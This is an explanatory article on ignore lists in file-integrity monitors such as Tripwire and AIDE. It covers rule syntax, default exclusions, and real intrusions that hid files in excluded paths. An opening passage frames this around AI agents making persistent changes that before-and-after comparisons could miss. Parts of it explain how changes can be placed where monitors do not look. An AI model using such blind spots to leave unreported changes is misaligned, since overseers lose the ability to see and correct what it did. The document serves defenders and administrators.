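# Ignore lists in file-integrity monitoring and the changes an AI agent could leave unseen

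## What does a file-integrity monitor record, and what does an ignore rule change?

A file-integrity monitor is a program that records the state of chosen files on a computer and later reports how the files differ from that trusted record, called the baseline. Some files change constantly in normal operation, and a report of every change would be too long to read, so monitors let administrators write rules about what to ignore. A change that falls under such a rule may never be noticed.

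The same difficulty arises with AI agents, which are language models that act on a computer through tools such as a shell or a file editor. An agent can edit a start-up script or leave a program in a temporary directory, and other programs can read or run that file after the session ends. A change is persistent if it continues to have effects after the session or process that made it has ended. Comparing the files before and after an agent's work is one way to find such changes, provided the comparison covers the changed files.

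Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University wrote Tripwire, the best-known early monitor, over two months in 1992. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) describes it as a response to repeated break-ins on the Internet and to the trouble administrators had in finding all the intruders' back doors. A test version was released on 2 November 1992 and the formal version in December 1993. *Experiences with Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1994) estimates that several thousand sites were using it by early 1994. By then, Kim and Spafford had heard of at least seven cases in which it alerted administrators to an intruder. At dozens of sites, it reported hundreds of altered programs that a colleague had changed without following the local notification policy.

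Tripwire became a commercial product in 1997, and an open-source version followed in October 2000. By then, Rami Lehti and Pablo Virolainen of Tampere University of Technology had begun AIDE, the Advanced Intrusion Detection Environment, as a free replacement. Open Source Tripwire now appears dormant. RepositoryStats' *Tripwire / tripwire-open-source* page lists eight releases, the latest on 31 March 2018, and the project's SourceForge notice gives 2.4.3.7 as the current version. AIDE is actively maintained. According to the *aide* package page of Debian, a Linux distribution, version 0.19.5 arrived on 22 October 2026, along with security updates for older Debian releases. A further packaging revision reached Debian's testing branch on 12 November.

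### The cycle of baseline and comparison

The administrator first writes a configuration file that lists the files and directories to watch and the properties to check for each. When the administrator runs the command to initialise the monitor, it goes through the list and writes one database entry for each file it finds.

Most of an entry comes from the inode, a small record that a Unix file system keeps about each file, separate from the file's contents. The inode holds the file's owner and group, its size, the number of names (links) that point to it, and the permission bits, which control who may read, write or run it. It also holds the times of the last access, the last modification of the contents, and the last change to the inode itself. Each inode has a number, so if a program deletes a file and writes a new one under the same name, the new file will usually have a different inode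 number even if everything else looks the same.

An intruder with full administrator rights can alter a file without changing its length, then reset its timestamps. The monitor therefore also reads the whole file and computes a hash, a short fixed-length value that two different files are very unlikely to share. Kim and Spafford tested several hash functions on 254,686 files from seven computers at Purdue and Sun Microsystems. They counted more than 24,000 collisions for a 16-bit checksum, five for a 32-bit one and none for any of three 128-bit digests.

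Accidental collisions are less of a concern than those an attacker searches for. On an ordinary workstation of the time, finding a file that matched a given 16-bit value took 0.42 seconds, and matching a 32-bit value took four hours. A search on 130 workstations over several weeks found no match for a 128-bit digest. Some digests of that period are no longer preferred. AIDE's release history, *NEWS* (2025), shows that version 0.19 replaced MD5 with SHA3-256 in the default set of attributes and scheduled MD5 and SHA-1 for removal.

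Anyone who can rewrite the baseline can make an altered file look original. Kim and Spafford therefore advised administrators to build the baseline on an isolated machine, from a clean copy of the operating system, and to move it to read-only media immediately. Many administrators found the clean installation too much trouble and used a machine they believed to be sound. At one site, this "safe baseline" was the first machine the intruders had attacked. *The AIDE manual*, by Lehti, Haber and colleagues, recommends keeping the program and its configuration file on the read-only medium too, because an attacker who can edit the configuration can choose which files the monitor skips.

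At each later check, often once a day, the monitor scans the files again and compares the new entries with the baseline. An entry found only in the new scan means a file was added, and one found only in the baseline means a file was deleted. If a file has an entry in both, the monitor compares the two attribute by attribute. Kim and Spafford print a report from September 1993 about `/.rhosts`, a file that lists remote machines whose users may log in without a password. The report lists the expected modification time, 14 September at 20:05, beside the observed one, 17 September at 13:46. Those values cannot show who made the change or whether they had permission, so a person has to investigate.

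If the change was legitimate, the administrator accepts the new state into the baseline, and the change no longer appears in later reports. This step is easy to do carelessly. The AIDE manual recommends replacing the trusted database only by hand, however often the administrator generates new ones.

### Three kinds of ignoring

Administrators speak of "ignoring" a file in three quite different situations, which leave different amounts of evidence behind.

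A path exclusion keeps every file that matches a path pattern out of the baseline and the comparison, so the monitor records neither an earlier state of the file nor a new one. If a program creates, alters or deletes a matching file, the monitor's records will not show it.

An attribute mask keeps a file monitored but ignores changes to some of its attributes. The configuration file for early Tripwire, *tw.config* (1993), defines a template `L` for logs. Under `L`, Tripwire checks the permissions, inode number, link count, owner and group, but ignores the size, the access and modification times and both hashes. Somebody could rewrite every line of such a file without causing a report, although a change of owner would still be reported. AIDE has finer masks for logs, which allow appended text and little else. The policy reference for Tripwire 2.4 names a mask, `IgnoreAll`, that ignores every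 attribute but still tracks whether the file is present, which a path exclusion does not. The path exclusions and attribute masks in force on a machine together make up its ignore list.

In the remaining kind of ignoring, the monitor finds a difference during the comparison but leaves it out of the report. AIDE has several settings that do this. `report_ignore_changed_attrs` omits changes to the named attributes wherever they occur, while `ANF` (allow new files) applies to a single rule. When a new file appears under that rule, AIDE records it in the new database but not in the report. An administrator who then adopts the new database as the baseline has accepted a file that never appeared in a report, though anyone who inspects the database can find its entry.

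Kim and Spafford doubted that global filters on a monitor's output could remove the noise and still preserve the interesting events. They preferred to have the administrator decide, entry by entry, which events the monitor should generate. The developers of AIDE gave a similar warning in 2019, when version 0.16.2 began to record more of a file's extended attributes (extra labels that a file system can store with a file), which could flood the next report with expected changes. They said users could suppress the attribute, but this would also hide unexpected and possibly malicious changes.

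### The rules on a small directory tree

The sample configuration that Kim and Spafford published in 1994 contains both path exclusions and attribute masks. Cut to five entries and without its comments, it looks like this:

```
/etc          R
!/etc/lp
/etc/passwd   R+12
/etc/mtab     L
=/var/tmp     R
```

`R` is the template for files that should not change. The prefix `!` excludes a directory and its contents, while `=` excludes only the contents. The original excludes `/etc/lp`, which holds printer logs, on only one named machine. The `+12` on the password file, which has the comment "you can't be too careful" beside it, selects two hashes that `R` already includes.

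Suppose that the machine holds these files:

```
/etc
    passwd
    mtab
    lp/
        log
/var
    tmp/
        notes
        build/
            out
```

Tripwire records the directory `/etc`. It records `passwd` in full and `mtab`, the list of mounted file systems, under the looser log template. It does not record `lp` or `log`. `/var` has no entry because no line in the configuration names it. Tripwire records the directory `/var/tmp` but not `notes`, `build` or `out`.

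The entry for `/var/tmp` still helps detect some changes. When a program adds or deletes a file directly inside `/var/tmp`, the directory's modification time changes, so the next report will list the directory as changed without identifying the file. Editing `notes` in place or adding a file inside `build` doesn't change the modification time of `/var/tmp`.

Tripwire 2.4 keeps `!`, which it calls a "stop point", and replaces `=` with a setting called `recurse`. When `recurse` is 0, the monitor examines the directory's inode but nothing inside the directory.

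AIDE's rules look much the same, but the path in them is a regular expression, a pattern that can match many paths. AIDE compares the pattern with the full path from the start. Unless the pattern ends with `$`, the path may continue beyond it, so `/var/tmp` also matches `/var/tmpold`. A regular rule gives a pattern and a set of attributes to record. An `=` rule covers only the directory itself, or also its immediate contents if the pattern ends in a slash. Negative rules begin with `!` or, since version 0.19 of April 2025, with `-`.

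The table shows which parts of `/var/tmp` enter the baseline under each form of rule. A negative rule only excludes files that another rule would include, so each one here is paired with a broader rule, `/var R`, which would otherwise record everything. The other rules are used alone.

| Rule | `/var/tmp` | `notes` | `build` | `build/out` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire 1: `/var/tmp R` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
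| Tripwire 1: `!/var/tmp` | no | no | no | no |
| Tripwire 1: `=/var/tmp R` | yes | no | no | no |
| AIDE: `/var/tmp R` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AIDE: `=/var/tmp R` | yes | no | no | no |
| AIDE: `=/var/tmp/ R` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| AIDE before 0.19: `!/var/tmp$` | no | no | no | no |
| AIDE from 0.19: `!/var/tmp$` | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AIDE from 0.19: `-/var/tmp$` | no | no | no | no |

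From version 0.19 onwards, the rule `!/var/tmp$` makes AIDE leave out the directory itself but record everything in it. Before 0.19, a `!` rule that matched a directory also excluded everything below it. AIDE now descends into the directory and tests each path separately, and `/var/tmp/notes` does not match a pattern that ends at `tmp`. Without the `$`, the pattern would match every path below the directory, so the whole subtree would still be excluded. The new `-` rule restores the old behaviour by not descending into the directory. The 0.19.1 manual page still includes the example `!/dev$` with the explanation that it ignores the `/dev` directory structure, which seems to be left over from the earlier meaning.

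In *NEWS*, the notices that accompany Debian's AIDE package, Haber (2024) told administrators to check their own `!` rules by hand. Among the rules that Debian ships, the change affected only one file. An administrator who missed the notice would probably get longer reports, because files previously outside the baseline would appear as additions. This would be a nuisance, but it is safer than leaving files out of the reports.

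An ignore rule can also be added after the baseline exists. Tripwire's first version applied the attribute mask stored in the baseline, so a later edit to the configuration file could not weaken the checks on a file already recorded there. AIDE 0.19 applies its rules only to files on the disk and no longer to entries in the old database, so a file whose path is newly excluded appears in the next report as removed. Once the administrator accepts a new baseline, later reports no longer show that removal.

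How much the exclusions matter depends partly on what the configuration covers by default. Until 2006, Debian's default AIDE rules covered only the static parts of the file system. In May of that year, Haber announced that the default would instead cover the entire file system and exclude the parts that change, so as to "allow only changes that we know are harmless". A directory that nobody had thought about used to go unwatched, but since the change AIDE watches it until somebody writes a rule to exclude it.

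## Why are logs, caches and temporary directories left out?

Logs, caches and temporary directories are usually left out to save the reader's time, because a person has to judge every change the monitor reports. Kim and Spafford pointed out that administrators expect most files to change. Programs write to logs, programmers update source code and people revise documents. These changes wouldn't normally concern an administrator, but a change to a system program would. If the monitor reports everything, the reports grow long and the reader is more likely to miss an important change.

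Kim and Spafford made the point with an invented administrator called Ellen, who runs 50 networked Unix machines from nearly a dozen vendors. One morning she learns that somebody logged in at 3 a.m. with full administrator rights, on her own workstation and several other machines, and deleted the accounting and audit files. She needs to know which other files the intruder altered. A monitor could show her, if its report is short enough to read. Kim and Spafford thought that 300 lines per machine per day would be "self-defeating", too much for even the most dedicated administrator. Ellen's 50 machines would produce 15,000 lines a day, which would take her eight hours and twenty minutes to read at two seconds a line.

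The 300 lines come from a made-up example, but a machine doesn't have to be very busy to produce that many. Red Hat's *File Integrity Operator*, the documentation of a tool that runs AIDE across a cluster of servers, includes a sample report covering 31,553 files on one machine. If slightly less than 1% of them changed in a day and each took up one line, the report would be 300 lines long.

### Filtering the output instead

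Kim and Spafford preferred to have the monitor report only events of interest, rather than report everything and pass the output through a filter. They doubted that a global filter could separate those events from noise, and they feared that global rules would interfere with unusual local policies.

Access times illustrate both problems. A file's access time can change whenever a program reads the file, so a report that includes access times might list thousands of files and make a dangerous change of ownership easy to miss. But Kim and Spafford also describe "trap files", which an administrator plants to catch intruders or nosy users. A new access time on a trap file is evidence that somebody has read it, and this use gave Tripwire its name. A filter that dropped every change of access time would drop that evidence. With a separate rule for each entry, the administrator can ignore access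 times on ordinary files and watch them on the traps.

A filter, however, preserves the full record. Debian's AIDE package has an optional setting, `NOISE`, that removes lines matching a pattern from the daily report sent by mail. The package also includes an unfiltered copy. Debian intends the setting for changes that nobody needs to read about now but that may be useful to look up later. If Ellen discovers a break-in after a month, she can go back to the unfiltered reports. The monitor has no record of the earlier state of any path she excluded altogether. It must still scan and hash all the files when a filter is used, though, so the filter saves reading time but no computing time.

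### What manuals and default lists leave out

In the AIDE manual, Lehti and colleagues recommend excluding temporary directories, mail spools, log directories, the `proc` file system (where the kernel presents information about running processes as files), users' home directories, web content and anything else that changes regularly. They say that monitoring these would mean reading long reports. They recommend monitoring system programs, libraries and source files, along with directories that people seldom look in.

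They don't expect an administrator to get the list right at the first attempt. The administrator runs a check, trims the configuration, updates the database and repeats this as often as necessary, though they warn against ignoring too much. Even a well-trimmed configuration needs attention afterwards, because small legitimate changes accumulate after the baseline is taken until the report becomes unreadable.

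The advice covers logs and caches, where programs make nearly all the changes in fairly predictable ways, but also home directories and web content, where people make many of the changes. These last two can hold scripts and settings that other programs will use. A busy home directory may be just as noisy as a log, but its normal changes are harder to describe in advance.

Many administrators never write an ignore list from scratch because their software comes with one. The table compares five sets of defaults. Kaspersky's *File Integrity Monitor* documents a component of a commercial security product for Windows, and the list is from version 11. Red Hat's operator is version 1.4.0, for release 4.22 of its OpenShift platform. The hardening role from OpenStack (2015), an open-source cloud project, is a set of automated steps that configure a server securely. Its defaults have changed since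 2015, and the newest Ubuntu release in them is Focal, from 2020. The other two sets come from a user-maintained AIDE package for Arch Linux and Debian's own package.

| Defaults | What they leave out | Can the administrator change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Windows' temporary folder, event logs, caches, update and search databases, registry files, .NET folders | No |
| Red Hat | `/var`, `/opt` and some OpenShift files under `/etc` | Yes |
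| OpenStack | `/openstack`, `/opt`, `/run` and `/var` | Yes |
| Arch Linux | Logs, caches, spools and run-time files under `/var`, the package manager's records, `/usr/src`, `/usr/tmp`, backup files in `/etc` | Yes |
| Debian | Exceptions for particular programs; otherwise the whole file system is covered, including `/home` | Yes |

Like Kim and Spafford, Kaspersky says that the operating system constantly makes routine changes in these folders, which would clutter the reports. Unusually, the user cannot turn monitoring back on for these folders. Some of them are more than caches, such as `System32\config`, which holds files of the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. It is also not quite clear whether excluding a folder excludes everything below it. The list names `Microsoft.NET` and, separately, folders inside it, which suggests that it may not.

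The Arch package excludes particular directories in `/var`, such as `/var/log` and `/var/cache`, whereas the OpenStack role excludes all of `/var`. The broader rule takes less thought and upkeep, but it also leaves out anything in `/var` that should not change.

### False alarms and computing time

Noise has a more immediate effect in Red Hat's operator than it had for Ellen, because one changed file switches a machine's status from "Succeeded" to "Failed". In the sample report, the operator marks a machine as failed because somebody added one comment line to a network configuration file, although the other 31,552 files are unchanged. The operator waits only 15 minutes between checks by default, so it could soon mark many machines as failed after an ordinary software update.

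The release notes show how Red Hat dealt with such cases as they arose. Version 0.1.21 excluded four paths that change during updates, to prevent false positives. Version 1.3.1 stopped warnings about certificates that the platform manages itself. Version 1.3.6 handled links that moved during an update and made the next check fail.

Red Hat's operator also suspends its scans while the platform delivers a new configuration to a machine, then builds a new baseline once the update finishes. This prevents a large number of alerts about expected changes, but if another program altered a file during the update, the new baseline would include the altered file as trusted.

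OpenStack also left out some directories to save computing time. According to a comment in the role's defaults, Ubuntu's standard AIDE configuration makes the program go into "some terrible places", such as the directory that stores the file systems of containers (isolated environments that share one machine) and the disk images in `/opt`. These can be very large and therefore slow to hash. OpenStack warns that even with the exclusions, the first scan can take a long time and keep the processor and disks very busy, so the role builds a baseline only if the administrator asks for one. OpenStack later added `/run` to the list because its files are temporary and often change when services start and stop.

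### The cost of watching almost everything

Debian calls its default configuration "very paranoid" and warns that it will probably report more changes than the administrator needs to look at. The exclusions are in small rule files, most written for a particular program. Debian would like each program's package to include its own rule file. A machine without a certain mail server would then have no exclusions for that server's files.

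Someone has to maintain these rules, because programs change where they write and how they name their files, and a rule that was exact last year may now produce false reports. The changelog from Debian (2026) lists revised rules for ten programs, including a mail server and the printing system, in the package version of 6 September 2026. Eight of the thirteen package versions between April 2025 and September 2026 changed the rule for Samba, a file-sharing server.

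By default, Debian's daily job never replaces the baseline, so it reports every change again each day until the administrator accepts it. If 300 different files changed each day and none of the changes were accepted, the seventh report would contain 2,100 entries. Debian concedes that this will probably annoy all users but considers it the safest sensible default. The job cuts the mailed report after a set number of lines and adds a prominent notice saying so, and the reader has to open the log on the machine to see the rest. Debian suggests excluding home directories on computers whose users are often logged in, which can also shorten the scan considerably.

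A monitor can cover the whole file system without checking the contents of every file. Debian's main AIDE configuration defines an attribute mask called `VarFile` for files that vary. Under it, AIDE checks a file's type, owner, permissions and number of links, but not its size or any hash.

### How strong is the case for exclusion?

Monitoring a log with an unsuitable rule may be worse than excluding it. Red Hat Enterprise Linux used to come with an AIDE configuration that watched `/var/log` and expected the files there to grow. Most servers, however, rotate their logs, which means that a program periodically sets the old log aside and starts an empty one. Red Hat's bug report *Default aide.conf file is not aligned with RHEL standards* describes a test in which a support engineer rotated the logs and AIDE reported that the firewall's log had shrunk from 759 bytes to nothing. This happened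 every time. Red Hat has since replaced the default file.

An intruder who emptied the log would produce the same line in the report as a routine rotation. An administrator who saw that line at every rotation would have good reason to ignore it, and the monitor would then be spending time on a useless check. Excluding the log would lose little in practice, and would at least make the gap visible in the configuration.

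Kaspersky, Red Hat, OpenStack and Debian justify their exclusions as ways to reduce clutter, false alarms or computing time, but the documents cited here don't give the number of reports with and without the exclusions. Any claim about how much reading they save therefore has to rest on examples like Ellen's.

Suppose Ellen can spend an hour a day on her 15,000 lines. At two seconds a line, she reads 1,800 of them, or 12%. If a single line records the intruder's change, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the output, she has a 12% chance of seeing it that day. If she excludes enough volatile paths to cut the output to 1,800 lines, she can read all of it and will see the change whenever it lies outside the excluded paths. The exclusions help her as long as the chance of that is more than 12%. If it is 50%, they make her about four times as likely to see the change. The best argument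 for leaving paths out is that she can read all of the shorter report, even though the full one contains more evidence.

The calculation favors exclusion in one respect, because it assumes that Ellen reads the lines in random order. She could instead sort the output so that system programs come first, read for an hour and keep the rest for later. That would give her most of the benefit of exclusion without losing the record, if her machines can handle the full scan. The calculation also assumes that the intruder chooses a place without regard to the exclusions. An intruder who knew a published default list could keep every change inside the excluded paths, and Ellen would then see none of them, however carefully she read.

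## What can change unseen under an excluded path?

A path exclusion hides every change to the files it covers, including changes the administrator never meant to ignore. An administrator might exclude a printer's spool directory, where jobs wait to be printed, because the print service creates and deletes files there all day. The exclusion would also hide a new program, a new subdirectory or a change in a file's owner. Kim and Spafford expect a log's size to change, but they call a change in its inode number, owner or permissions "cause for alarm". Excluding the log would hide all of these changes.

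Less drastic rules would still report some of these changes. According to a comment in Tripwire's configuration notes, `!` stops the program "from even looking" in a directory, while the template `E` still reports added and deleted files. The later `IgnoreAll` also reports them. The table compares how `!`, `E` and the log template `L` handle changes inside a directory.

| Change | `!` (path exclusion) | `E` (ignore every attribute) | `L` (log template) |
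|---|---|---|---|
| A program appends text to a file | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Somebody rewrites a file in place | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Somebody changes a file's owner or permissions | not reported | not reported | reported |
| A new file or subdirectory appears | not reported | reported | reported |
| A file disappears | not reported | reported | reported |

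Replacing an exclusion with any of the three rules would reveal new files, but not a file rewritten in place. `L` would also reveal a change of permissions, which can do harm even if nobody adds or edits a file. For example, making a private mail spool readable to every user exposes the messages.

### Patterns that cover too much

AIDE's rules are regular expressions, so an exclusion can also cover files that the administrator meant to watch. For example, the AIDE manual uses the rule `!/var/adm/utmp$` to exclude `/var/adm/utmp`, a file that records who is logged in. Lehti and colleagues point out that without the `$`, an intruder could create a directory whose path starts with `/var/adm/utmp`, and AIDE would ignore everything in it. This is still true after the change to `!` in version 0.19.

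Another example concerns `/var/log/messages`, a general system log. The administrator wants to watch the current log and skip the older copies, which have names such as `messages.0` and `messages.1`:

```
/ R
=/var/log/messages$ R+a
!/var/log/messages.*
```

In a regular expression, `.*` matches any text, including none, so the last line also matches `messages` itself. AIDE checks the negative rules last, so it leaves the current log out of the database and does not watch it, even though the configuration has a line written specifically to watch that file. Because the rules are valid, AIDE gives no error message about the mistake.

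The manual's corrected rule is `!/var/log/messages\.[0-9]$`, which covers only ten names. Lehti and colleagues warn that an intruder could still give a directory one of these names if no file already had it. AIDE 0.19 and later would skip only the directory's own entry and report the files inside it as additions. Since version 0.16, released in 2016, AIDE has also let administrators restrict a rule to one type of file. With an `f` after the pattern, the rule excludes only regular files, so AIDE would record the directory too.

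The order of the rules can also matter. AIDE arranges them in a tree that resembles the directory tree, looks for the deepest part of the tree that fits the file, and uses the first matching rule there. In the manual's example, a strict rule for `/` comes before a looser one for `/etc`. AIDE applies the strict rule to the `/etc` directory, so a change to a file inside it can produce an unwanted line about the directory's timestamps. An administrator will probably notice the extra line. If the looser rule came first, AIDE would omit checks the administrator had asked for, which is much harder to notice. Lehti and colleagues recommend putting the most general rules last.

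*systemd exclude rules don't take effect*, a bug report on Ubuntu's Launchpad tracker, describes an AIDE exclusion that had no effect until the user placed it before all the other rules. Nobody has confirmed the report, and it is hard to reconcile with the manual, which says AIDE checks negative rules last wherever they appear. The failure was relatively safe because AIDE recorded more files than the user wanted.

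A pattern's meaning can also change when the administrator upgrades the monitor. AIDE's developers warned that version 0.16 might match files differently because of a new regular-expression library and a correction to the handling of `.*`. The package history from AlmaLinux, a Red Hat-compatible Linux distribution, records an upgrade from version 0.16 to 0.19.2, which also includes the later change to `!`. Some users noticed the upgrade immediately because AIDE no longer recognised one of their settings and stopped with an error, but a `!` rule that now covers fewer files is still valid and causes no such error.

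### Ignoring only what the service creates

Lehti and colleagues warn that an intruder might put tools in a directory that the monitor ignores completely. Their example is `/var/spool/lp`, where the print service keeps its temporary files. They recommend ignoring only files that match the format the service keeps creating, and ending the pattern with `$`.

AIDE's path rules examine names and not contents, so "format" here has to mean the way the service names its files. Suppose that it calls them `job` followed by a number. The administrator could write:

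```
!/var/spool/lp/job[0-9]+$ f
```

If a broader rule covers `/var`, AIDE will now report a file called `notes` or any new subdirectory. The exclusion still hides any regular file whose name matches it, whatever the file contains, and any change to that file's permissions.

An attribute mask would reveal the permission change, but on its own it would also report every new and finished print job. In AIDE, the administrator can prevent this by adding `ANF` for new files and `ARF` for removed ones. The new database will still have an entry for each new file. For a busy spool directory, this seems better than an exclusion if there is time to scan it.

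The manual's sample configuration doesn't follow this advice. It contains the rules `!/var/log/.*` and `!/var/spool/.*`, with the comment that these directories change too often. The second rule excludes the contents of `/var/spool/lp`, which the manual later says not to ignore completely. The sample still monitors the `/var/log` and `/var/spool` directories themselves, because each pattern requires a slash after the directory's name. A new file directly inside `/var/log` would therefore produce a line in the report, but so would every routine log rotation.

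An administrator who copied the sample configuration would have no record of any file in either directory, though the sample may have been meant mainly to show the syntax. In 2021 the AIDE project removed the sample and the manual from its releases as "outdated", but the manual is still on the project's website.

### What the hidden files can do

The harm from a hidden change depends on what other programs do with the file. The contents of excluded places fall into three classes.

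| Class | Examples | What a hidden change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Passive data | Log text, old mail, cached pictures | Destroy or falsify evidence, or store stolen information |
| Data that a program reads and acts on | Scheduled jobs, mail queues, personal settings | Make a trusted program do something its owner did not intend |
| Code that a program loads | Scripts in a web directory, plug-ins, programs in a home directory | Run instructions chosen by whoever made the change |

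A single directory can contain more than one of these classes. A home directory or a web directory can contain all three, and the AIDE manual recommends excluding both kinds of directory. Some caches also hold code.

A file can also move from one class to another without changing. A log is passive data as long as only people read it. If the administrator installs a tool that reads the log and blocks any network address with too many failed logins, the log then controls who can connect. It still changes constantly, which was the original reason for excluding it, but the exclusion now hides changes that matter more. An administrator who reviews an ignore list therefore needs to know which programs read the excluded files, as well as how often the files change.

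### The need for a trigger

A stored file does nothing until some event, called its trigger, makes it take effect. A program left in a temporary directory takes effect only when a person or another program runs it, a false setting only when a program reads it, and a falsified log only when somebody relies on it.

The trigger often depends on a file in a monitored place. For a program to run every time the machine starts, the start-up configuration normally has to refer to it, and on Unix systems much of that configuration is in `/etc`. The monitor can report the changed start-up file even if it never examines the program. The report will not name the program, though. It also will not show which line of the start-up file changed, because the baseline contains a hash of that file and not a copy. The administrator has to compare the file with a backup and follow any unfamiliar path into the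 excluded directory.

Lehti and colleagues describe a break-in that leaves similar evidence. An intruder collects network traffic in a log file and replaces `ls`, the command that lists files, with a version that hides the log. If the log is in an excluded directory, the monitor cannot report it. But `ls` is one of the system programs that the manual says to monitor, and its hash will have changed.

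This protection depends on how closely the monitor checks the trigger. The manual's sample configuration checks only the permissions, inode number, user and group of files in `/etc`. Editing a start-up script in place would change none of these. An editor that saves by writing a new file and renaming it would give the script a new inode number, so whether AIDE reports an edit would depend on the editor. The sample would therefore miss the contents of the spool directory and some of the changes in `/etc` that could put those contents to use.

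In other cases, the trigger already exists, so nobody has to change a monitored file. A web server may run any script in a certain directory. On many Unix systems, the job scheduler reads its tables from `/var/spool/cron`, so a new table there takes effect without any other change. The manual's sample excludes this directory along with the rest of `/var/spool`.

Mourani's *The /etc/tw.config* gives a sample Tripwire configuration from 1999 that skips the contents of `/var/spool` except for `/var/spool/cron`, which has its own entry. Tripwire would report a new cron table or a change of owner. However, the entry uses the log template, so somebody could edit an existing table in place without causing a report. The read-only template would be better for these tables, unless users change their scheduled jobs so often that the reports become a nuisance.

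An administrator can judge the risk of any proposed exclusion by checking how programs use the files it covers. The risk is lower if no program acts on the files, or if a program would act on them only after a change to a closely monitored file. It is much higher if a program automatically reads or runs whatever it finds in the directory.

### The gap between scans

A monitor that scans once a day can also miss changes in paths that aren't excluded, because it doesn't check them between scans. If a program creates a file after one scan and deletes it before the next, neither scan records the file.

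If a lasting change happens at a random moment in a monitored place, a daily scan will find it after 12 hours on average and an hourly scan after 30 minutes. In an excluded directory, the same change can go undetected for years, however often the monitor runs. Temporary changes in a monitored place may also leave traces, such as new timestamps on a file that was altered and restored, or a new modification time on a directory that briefly held an extra file.

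Scans that run too often can overlap. Kim and Spafford heard of two large sites that ran Tripwire every hour with all its hashes enabled, and each run was still going when the next one started. Kim and Spafford added an option to skip some of the hashes, and they suggest computing a fast checksum every hour and the slower, more secure hashes once a day.

Another approach is to check fewer files more often. Tripwire's *twpolicy.4*, the policy reference for version 2.4, describes a severity number that the administrator can attach to each rule. A check can be limited to rules above a chosen severity. An administrator could give high numbers to start-up files and scheduler tables, check those every hour and leave everything else to the daily scan. This would shorten the time a trigger could go unnoticed, including one that runs a file in an excluded directory.

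Editing the ignore list can permanently hide earlier changes to files. Tripwire recommends using its policy-update command to change the rules on a machine that already has a baseline. If the administrator creates a new policy file instead, Tripwire has to rebuild the baseline from the current files. The new baseline will include any change an intruder has made since the last check, even in directories that Tripwire has always watched.

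## Have human intruders used excluded paths?

Intruders have put files in places that security tools skip, but few such cases are public. Most involve antivirus software, and one involves an integrity checker.

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of intruders' techniques. The catalogue's *Hide Artifacts* (2024) has an entry on file and path exclusions, last revised on 12 May 2026. According to the entry, intruders may put their files in folders that antivirus programs or "other defensive capabilities" don't scan. If a default or well-known exclusion already exists, they don't have to tamper with the tool's settings. The entry gives only one example from a real intrusion, by a group called Turla, so it doesn't show how common the technique is.

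### Ivanti's integrity checker

Ivanti makes gateways that let employees reach a company's network from outside. Its Integrity Checker Tool looks for files on the gateway that don't match the expected ones. One version of the tool is built into the gateway and another is external.

In early 2024, intruders were breaking into these gateways through newly discovered flaws. The Hacker News (2024), a security news site, reported that the security firm Mandiant had found an encrypted copy of the intruders' malware in a directory that the checker skipped. Another firm, Eclypsium, had pointed out that the checker skipped a dozen directories, so an intruder could leave a back door in one of them and the gateway would still pass the check.

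The finding does not show why the intruders chose that directory. They could have learned about the exclusions in advance, since a virtual version of the gateway was free to download, but they may have chosen the directory for another reason.

*Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure*, an advisory of 29 February 2024 from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, describes a wider failure of the checker. CISA's investigators found web shells, scripts that let an intruder run commands through a web server, on some gateways where the checker had reported no mismatched files. CISA warned that the checker could give "a false sense of security".

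Excluded directories could explain some of these clean results, but CISA doesn't name them as the cause. It describes intruders who overwrote files and reset timestamps to make a gateway look clean. It also lists a script that tampered with the built-in checker's files, which is a different weakness from an exclusion.

CISA also reported that its researchers, working in a laboratory, had deceived the checker and kept full control of a gateway after a factory reset. Ivanti replied that the technique did not work in live environments and that no successful persistence had been observed there. CISA says its incident responders had seen these techniques in use. This disagreement about factory resets is separate from the finding of web shells on gateways that the checker had reported as clean.

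Ivanti released a new external checker on 27 February, and Mandiant said it helped detect these attempts at persistence. In a later campaign, according to Mandiant, Ivanti and its customers identified the break-ins partly through the checker. Those intruders must have changed something the tool examined, so a checker with exclusions can still catch intruders who leave traces outside the excluded paths.

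### How antivirus exclusions differ

The other cases involve antivirus programs, which also skip files by path but look for something else in the files they do examine.

| | Antivirus program | File-integrity monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Content or behaviour that resembles malware | Differences from the baseline |
| When it looks | Often when a program writes or opens a file, and also in scheduled scans | Usually in scheduled scans |
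| Why administrators exclude paths | To keep it from blocking or slowing other programs | To shorten reports and scans |
| A harmless new file in a watched directory | Normally no alert | Reported |
| A new kind of malware in a watched directory | May go unnoticed | Reported |

Antivirus scanners and integrity monitors both skip excluded files, so an intruder who can find a published list of exclusions can use it against either tool. But the last two rows show that excluding a directory from an integrity monitor saves more reading and also gives up more detection. The monitor would have reported a new program there even if no antivirus company had ever seen it.

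### Turla and LunarWeb

MITRE's one example comes from ESET, a Slovak security company that investigated break-ins at a European foreign ministry and its diplomatic missions. ESET found a back door on the ministry's servers and named it LunarWeb. ESET attributed the break-ins with medium confidence to Turla, an espionage group believed to be part of Russia's security service, the FSB. MITRE's example omits the confidence level.

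ESET mentions exclusions in only one clause, which says that an installation component on one server could write two temporary files to "a directory excluded from scanning". ESET does not say which product skipped the directory or who had excluded it. The intruders, or a component that ESET did not identify, then moved the files to a Windows system folder and set the back door to start from there, so the excluded directory held the files only during installation.

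ESET says the intruders took care during installation to avoid scanning by security software, which suggests that they chose the directory deliberately. However, its list of the ATT&CK techniques in this case does not include exclusions. ESET believes the intruders had used these tools since at least 2020, but it does not say that the excluded directory is why they went undetected for so long.

Even without an exclusion, an integrity monitor that scanned daily could easily have missed the temporary files, because the intruders could have moved them before the next scan. The monitor would have been more likely to report the new files in the system folder, because they had to stay there for the back door to keep working.

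### Kaseya and REvil

A much larger case began on 2 July 2021 and involved Kaseya, which sells software that companies use to manage other businesses' computers remotely. *Independence Day* (2021), a report by the British antivirus company Sophos, describes how criminals used this software to send a malicious update to hundreds of businesses. The update installed REvil, ransomware that encrypts a victim's files so that the criminals can demand payment.

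Kaseya required its customers to exclude certain folders from antivirus scanning, including the working folder where updates arrived. Sophos says this let the ransomware's installer arrive "without scrutiny". The criminals did not have to find out which folders each victim had excluded, because the exclusions were part of the normal set-up. MITRE now advises software developers to limit their need for such exclusions.

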